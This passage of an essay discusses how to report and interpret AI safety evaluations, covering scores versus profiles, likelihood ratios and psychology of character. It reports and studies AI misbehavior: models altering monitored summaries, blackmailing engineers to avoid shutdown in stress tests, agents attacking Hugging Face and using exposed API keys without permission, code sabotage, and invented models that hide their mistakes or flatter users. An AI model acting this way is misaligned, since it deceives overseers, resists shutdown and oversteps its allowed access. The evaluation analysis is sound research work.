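One behavior, altering summaries, did come with rates. The models altered 2.15% of the summaries OpenAI monitored in GPT-5.6 Sol's training and 0.27% in GPT-6 Astra's, so the behavior was about an eighth as common in Astra's training. A description of a single altered summary couldn't have shown that improvement, but a reader couldn't learn from the percentages alone what the models had been hiding.

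Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains that any OpenAI employee can flag a case of unexpected model behavior, and safety staff then investigate and decide whether to disclose it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, but complex cases have no fixed timetable. Complex cases may include the most serious ones, so the cases published so far could give too mild a picture.

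The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI wants to work with other developers, outside researchers and regulators to develop more objective criteria for disclosure. Shared criteria would make companies easier to compare. Until they exist, a company that has published six incidents may have worse models than one that has published none, or it may just disclose more.

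### Arguments for a single score

A buyer choosing between 20 chatbots can't easily compare 20 long reports, each with its own tests. In insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), MLCommons' president, Peter Mattson, says companies are building AI into their products with "no standardized way of evaluating product safety". MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark gives them the same test for every model, which is better than comparing developers' own claims. But MLCommons designed it for low-risk chat applications, so a hospital shouldn't use it to choose an agent that can edit patient records.

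Mattson also wants grades that a nonexpert can understand and reason with. A grade is easier to understand than a conditional value at risk or a table of 20 rates per 100,000 turns, but people may misread it. On this scale, "Good" means roughly as safe as a group of small open models on the same prompts, though it sounds like a judgment that the chatbot is safe.

A fixed score also limits selective reading. Suppose a developer compares two equally safe models on 40 independent measures and treats a difference as real if it would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The probability of at least one false difference is

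1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

The developer could advertise the measures on which the new model did better, and a critic could quote those on which it did worse. Neither can pick measures this way if an outside organization sets the score's categories and weights in advance. But they can still choose which organization's score to quote, and a developer can concentrate on the categories that raise the score.

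### Arguments for a profile

With a profile, a developer can't use gains in one area to offset losses in another. OpenAI's summary of GPT-6 Astra describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI also found it harder to monitor. Someone combining these findings into one safety score would have to decide how large a drop in misbehavior makes up for a reduced ability to detect it. A customer that does no monitoring might care only about the misbehavior, while a company that relies on monitoring to stop dangerous actions might care more about the reduced ability to detect it.

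Different customers can also apply a profile to their own circumstances. The update to the invented chatbot halves the failure rate in ordinary conversations but raises it to 20% in crisis conversations. The table shows the effect on services with different shares of crisis conversations.

| Service | Crisis share | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework helper | 0.1% | 1% | 0.52% |
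| General chatbot | 1% | 1% | 0.70% |
| Counseling service | 50% | 1% | 10.25% |

The homework helper should probably install the update, provided it sends students in crisis to a person, but the counseling service should refuse the update. A single score based on the general chatbot's traffic would have badly misled the counseling service.

Many people read only the first page of a system card and rely on its summary, so they are unlikely to do these calculations, and the developer still chooses the headline. This is the usual objection to publishing a profile, but it is a reason to write better summaries, which experts can check against the detailed results. Software could also do the arithmetic for a customer who entered its own mix of conversations and severity weights.

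Another option is to publish an overall grade but cap it at the grade in the worst category. The AILuminate example with 70 violations in one category would then get a Poor instead of a Very Good. The cap would make results noisier. Suppose a model has a true violation rate of 2% in each of twelve categories, the same as the reference system. In a test with 1,000 prompts per category, there is roughly a 1 in 7 chance that at least one category would exceed 30 violations by bad luck, lowering the overall grade to Fair. Using more prompts per category would reduce that chance.

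### What a report needs to contain

Readers who care about frequency and readers who care about severity can use the same report if it contains enough information. Here is a short invented report on the chatbot after its update.

| | Ordinary conversations | Crisis conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 99% | 1% |
| Conversations sampled at random | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Mild failures | 49 | 900 |
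| Severe failures | 1 | 100 |
| Overall failure rate (95% interval) | 0.5% (0.38% to 0.66%) | 20% (18.9% to 21.1%) |
| Extra prompts used to search for worst cases | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Worst case found | Deleted a user's only copy of a thesis | Discouraged a suicidal user from calling for help |

The developer oversampled crisis conversations because a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain only about 100 of them. If 20 of those failed, the true crisis failure rate could plausibly be from 13% to 29%. With 5,000 crisis conversations, that range is much narrower.

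But the report has to explain this sampling. Someone who simply added up the columns would count 1,050 failures in 15,000 conversations and get a failure rate of 7%. Using the shares of traffic instead gives the correct rate:

0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.695%.

Scaled up in the same way to a million conversations, the sample implies about 99 severe failures in ordinary conversations and 200 in crisis conversations. The estimate of 99 rests on one observed failure, so the true number could easily be as low as 3 or as high as 550. The overall interval for ordinary conversations does not show this uncertainty, so the developer should publish an interval for each severity level as well as for the total.

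For "mild" and "severe" to be useful, the report must define them and give examples near the boundary. It should also count each level separately, as this one does, so that readers can apply their own weights instead of accepting those built into a combined score like SHARP's. It would also help to include who graded the conversations and how often they were wrong, because a single severe failure in 10,000 could be a false alarm.

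The worst cases came from the extra prompts, which the developer picked as likely to cause failures, so those cases don't belong in the rates. For its next report, the developer should repeat the search at the same size and with the same methods, because a search ten times as large could find a worse failure even if the model hadn't changed.

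## What ordinary and extreme behavior say about a model's values

A customer can use a behavioral profile to choose a chatbot without judging its values. Someone who wants to infer those values has to weigh the same observations differently, because the most harmful acts aren't always the most revealing. The OpenAI model that uploaded a file so it could cite that file as a source about lakes probably hurt nobody, but it's hard to think of an innocent explanation. The Claude models that broke into real companies' systems did something much more serious. But testers had told them they were in a simulation, and a model with good values might also attack a target it believed was imaginary.

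### How much an observation reveals

The *likelihood ratio* measures how much an observation favors one account of a model over another:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if account 1 is true) / P(observation, if account 2 is true).

To update our opinion of two accounts of a model's values, we multiply the odds we gave them beforehand by the ratio of the observation's probability under one account to its probability under the other. Severity doesn't appear in this formula. If both accounts make the observation equally probable, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

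Two invented accounts describe the same chatbot. In the "committed" account it values honesty, while in the "fair-weather" account it is honest only when it isn't under pressure. The chatbot is under pressure when telling the truth would put it at a disadvantage, as when it has to admit that it failed at a task.

| Observation | Probability, committed | Probability, fair-weather | Likelihood ratio |
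|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer to an ordinary question | 0.999 | 0.998 | 1.001 for committed |
| Lie in answer to an ordinary question | 0.001 | 0.002 | 2 for fair-weather |
| Honest answer under pressure | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 for committed |
| Lie under pressure | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 for fair-weather |

A person who thought the committed account nine times as likely as the other would, after one lie under pressure, think the fair-weather account slightly more likely (10 to 9). The number of ordinary honest answers it takes to cancel that lie is

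log 10 / log(0.999/0.998) ≈ 2,300.

Four honest answers under pressure would more than cancel it, since 1.9⁴ is about 13. Pressure makes good behavior more informative too.

A chatbot produces 2,300 ordinary answers very quickly, so this example doesn't show that ordinary behavior is worthless as evidence. A real sample would contain a few lies, so it would need to be larger, but about 7,500 answers from a committed chatbot would typically be enough to offset one lie under pressure. However, this relies on a difference of 1 in 1,000 between the two accounts' rates of honesty in ordinary answers. If the fair-weather chatbot were honest in 99.89% of ordinary answers instead of 99.8%, offsetting the lie would take about 23,000 honest answers. If it were honest in 99.9%, the same as the committed one, no number of honest answers would offset the lie.

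Measurement error can also easily hide a difference that small. A grader that wrongly flags 1 honest answer in 1,000 would double the committed chatbot's apparent rate of lying, making it look like the fair-weather one.

### Why the size of the search matters

The ratio of 10 assumes that a tester picked one pressure scenario and would have reported the result either way. Suppose instead that the tester tried 50 scenarios and reports only that at least one of them produced a lie. A fair-weather chatbot is practically certain to lie at least once in 50 tries. But a committed chatbot probably will too:

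1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.923.

The ratio is therefore 1/0.923, or about 1.08, and the report says almost nothing about which account is true.

| Scenarios tried | P(at least one lie), committed | P(at least one lie), fair-weather | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.226 | 0.969 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0.401 | 0.999 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 0.923 | 1.000 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.006 |

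The same shocking transcript of the lie could appear in every row, so a reader can't tell which row applies without knowing how many scenarios the tester tried.

The full count would be far more useful. In 50 scenarios, the committed chatbot lies 2.5 times on average and the fair-weather one 25 times. A count of ten or fewer lies favors the committed account, and a higher count favors the fair-weather one. If "at least one" meant exactly one, the result would favor the committed account by more than a trillion to one. Nobody should be that confident, because the calculation treats the scenarios as independent and ignores every other account of the chatbot. Still, a headline about a lying chatbot could be based on data that are mostly favorable to it.

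How cases were selected matters less to someone worried about harm than to someone judging a model's values. If a tester finds one prompt that makes an agent wipe an archive, people who keep archives want to know about it, whether the search took five attempts or 5,000. They need the number of attempts only to judge how likely they are to run into the problem. But a reader needs that number to draw any conclusion about the model's values, which is why readers can't treat the six cases OpenAI chose to publish as a random sample of its models' behavior.

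Selection also distorts people's opinions of one another. Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, starts from the fact that people are more likely to keep seeing someone they like. A bad first impression therefore tends to last, because it prevents the meetings that might have corrected it. Likewise, a customer who abandons a chatbot after one lie never sees the honest answers that would have followed.

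### What psychologists learned about character

Psychologists have argued for decades about how much anyone can infer from a single act. In 1979, Seymour Epstein showed that measurements of a person become more reliable when averaged over more occasions. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, explain that moods, situations and other passing influences affect each response but tend to cancel out in an average.

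The standard formula for this, named after Spearman and Brown, is

reliability of an average of k observations = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between two single observations. If r is only 0.1, one observation is a poor guide to the next. But an average over 40 observations has a reliability of 4/4.9, or about 0.82.

Diener and Larsen gave 42 students watches that went off at two random times a day for six weeks. Each time, the students recorded their feelings and what they were doing, producing 3,512 reports. Single responses were seldom very consistent, but average levels mostly were. The stability correlation over three weeks was 0.79 for positive feelings and 0.81 for negative ones.

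This supports judging a chatbot by a large sample of its conversations, but the average also reflects its users. A student's average week is evidence about the student because people partly choose their situations. Users choose a chatbot's situations, so its average behavior could change next month if different people sign up.

In 2001, William Fleeson had students report their current behavior five times a day for two to three weeks. Most of them varied considerably, and were outgoing at one hour and withdrawn at another. He proposed that a trait is a distribution of these momentary behaviors, so an extravert is someone who acts outgoing more often than other people do. *Whole Trait Theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2014) adds a second part to each trait, which explains what produces the distribution.

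A misbehavior rate describes the distribution of a model's behavior, but saying that the model "values honesty" is a claim about what produces that behavior. Two models can have the same rate for different reasons. One may rarely lie because it values honesty, and the other because users rarely give it a reason to lie. Researchers who study models have an advantage over psychologists because they can put a copy of a model in exactly the same situation 1,000 times, with no memory of the other attempts. A human participant would remember earlier attempts.

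In 1989, John Skowronski and Donal Carlston reviewed research on how people form impressions and argued that we give immoral acts so much weight because we pay most attention to behavior that separates one kind of person from another. Even thieves are honest most of the time, so an honest act is weak evidence of an honest character, while a theft is strong evidence against one because honest people rarely steal. For ability, good performances are the stronger evidence, because an excellent chess player can blunder but a poor one can't play like a champion.

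That is an informal likelihood ratio, and it's a good reason to take one clear lie seriously. But it depends on knowing that honest people hardly ever steal, and nobody has comparable knowledge of how often a well-meaning language model makes a false statement that looks like a lie. Models also garble things in ways that people don't. If those errors look like lies, the ratio could be much closer to 1 than it is for a person.

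### When almost everyone gives in

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes experiments in which small changes in a situation had large effects on behavior. In a 1969 experiment, people heard a crash and a woman's screams from the next room. Seventy percent of those who were alone helped, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an authority figure told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, and 65% continued to a level they believed was lethal.

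The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris concluded that most people lack compassion as a general character trait. Doris distinguishes *stability* (behaving the same way in similar situations) from *consistency* (behaving the same way across different situations). He and Harman accepted that people are stable but doubted that they are consistent.

Milgram's result also limits what we can learn about any one participant. Suppose a cruel person would certainly give the strongest shock. If 65% of ordinary people give it too, the likelihood ratio in favor of cruelty is only 1/0.65, or about 1.5, so even this terrible act barely distinguishes cruel people from everyone else. A participant who stopped early revealed much more. Pressure tests are therefore most informative about an individual when they are hard enough to tempt an agent with bad values, but not so hard that an agent with decent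 values usually fails too.

Some philosophers reply that such experiments are too artificial to judge character by. A study of 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in three countries found that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. That seems far more encouraging than the laboratory result, although most bystanders still didn't intervene. The recordings showed 16.29 bystanders on average, of whom 3.76 intervened.

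### Anthropic's blackmail scenarios

The same dispute arose over *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) recounts that the study placed models from across the industry in fictional ethical dilemmas, and that some of them took egregiously misaligned actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's shorter post on the same work, *Teaching Claude why*, puts the blackmail rate at up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

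This is a stress-test result, not a rate for real use, and "up to" marks it as the highest figure. Repeating one scenario 100 times gives strong evidence about stability in Doris's sense but little about consistency. A model that blackmails 96 times out of 100 in one plot has a strong tendency to do so in that plot, but finding out how far the tendency extends requires changing the plot.

Because models from several companies behaved this way, the result is also better evidence of how developers were training models in 2025 than of any one model's values. It resembles Milgram's experiment in that respect. For policymakers, a weakness common to the whole industry may be the more important finding.

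A frequent objection is that the model was only playing the villain in an obviously fictional story. If so, a model with good values might have written the same blackmail message, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. The Next Web (2026) dismisses this argument because the harm is the same whether or not the AI is acting a part. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection about the model's values. To answer it, a tester would have to show that the model blackmails just as often when it believes the situation is real, which is difficult because models label nearly all traditional tests as tests when asked.

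Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored perfectly on this evaluation, meaning that none resorted to blackmail. A drop from 96% to zero is impressive, but how much we can infer from it about the models' values depends on the training that produced it. When Anthropic trained models on prompts very similar to the evaluation, blackmail became much less common, yet the models did no better on a separate alignment assessment that the training hadn't targeted. A perfect score therefore can't distinguish a model that has acquired better values from one that has only learned how to handle this kind of story.

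The separate assessment offers better, though partial, evidence that something more general changed. Anthropic says its newer models have continued to improve on other behaviors in that assessment. According to The Next Web, the company wrote new training stories in which AI characters in similar situations refuse to do harm and explain why. The Jerusalem Post reports that teaching principles together with examples worked better than examples alone, and that Anthropic still regards agentic misalignment as an active problem.

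Leading models still misbehaved seriously under pressure after blackmail ended in one set of scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of failure by leading models working as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling, and coaching whistleblowers. These are case studies, so how much they reveal about the models in general depends on how many situations the researchers had to try to find them.

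Real events have changed the debate more, by showing that agents break important rules outside of stories. In 2025, a skeptic could dismiss the blackmail as fiction. Since then, hundreds of OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, and another OpenAI model has used exposed API keys without permission to look for a company's earnings. In both cases, the agents were pursuing assigned tasks by means nobody had allowed, and neither case involved blackmail or an attempt to avoid being shut down. This behavior fits a model that cares too much about finishing its work at least as well as one that wants to protect itself, so the incidents support the study's general warning more than its most famous scenario.

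### Typical conduct, pressure, or a map

One reason to judge a model's values by its typical conduct is that developers can observe millions of ordinary replies, and an average over many occasions is more reliable than a single act. Another is that ordinary conversations rarely look like tests. The deployment simulations by Williams and colleagues suit this approach, though they were designed to forecast misbehavior, not to infer values. If a model is considerate in almost everything it does, it seems unreasonable to judge its real character by one strange story, just as we don't usually judge people's real character by whether they obeyed in Milgram's experiment.

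The weakness of this position is that good conduct usually requires little sacrifice from a chatbot. A model gives up nothing by correctly naming the capital of France, for example. A chatbot committed to good conduct and one that behaves well only when doing so is easy will both answer correctly almost every time, and the difference between them may be too small to measure.

Some evaluators judge a model's values by how it behaves under pressure. To find out whether it values honesty, they give it a reason to lie. This is the right approach for anyone planning to give a model wide powers, because the danger will come when its task conflicts with its values. It also requires the most care, because the tester has to report every scenario tried, include some that a model with decent values would pass, and keep the model from recognizing the test. A developer who then trains the model on those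 scenarios can no longer use them as evidence of its values.

A third position is to describe how behavior varies with the situation instead of reaching a single verdict. Walter Mischel and his colleagues did this for children at a summer camp. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they recorded how aggressive each child was when a peer teased them, when a peer approached, and when an adult warned them. One child might react badly to teasing while another might not. Mischel called such a pattern of if-then relations a *behavioral signature*, and it can remain stable even though the child acts differently across situations.

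Two invented models show what an average would miss:

| Situation | Model J lies | Model K lies |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks an ordinary question | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The model has to report its own mistake | 20% | 1% |
| The truth would upset the user | 1% | 20% |

If the three situations are equally common, J and K lie equally often. They are also equally bad in their worst situations. But asking which is more honest wouldn't help a software company or a counseling service. J hides its failures, which should worry the software company more, and K flatters, which should worry the counseling service more.

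A map covers only the situations someone has tested, but people ask about a model's values to predict what it will do in the others. A long list of if-then rules can't help with that unless something connects them. The psychologist John Johnson made a related complaint about Mischel's theory, calling it a relabeling of beliefs and desires that common sense already recognizes. Some agents may also need a less detailed map than others. Diener and Larsen found that consistency depended partly on the student. Students who responded much the same at work and at play, for instance, were more likely than others to respond the same way alone and in company.

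The map is the best of the three positions for describing a model because it keeps the observations that the other two rely on. A claim about values is then worth adding only if it predicts behavior in situations that nobody has tested yet. If J has a general tendency to hide its mistakes, it should also misreport a failed experiment and a missed deadline. A tester can write down those predictions, try both situations and publish the results either way. If J lies only about code, it has what Doris would call a *local* trait, and its developer has a narrower problem than the word "dishonest" suggests.
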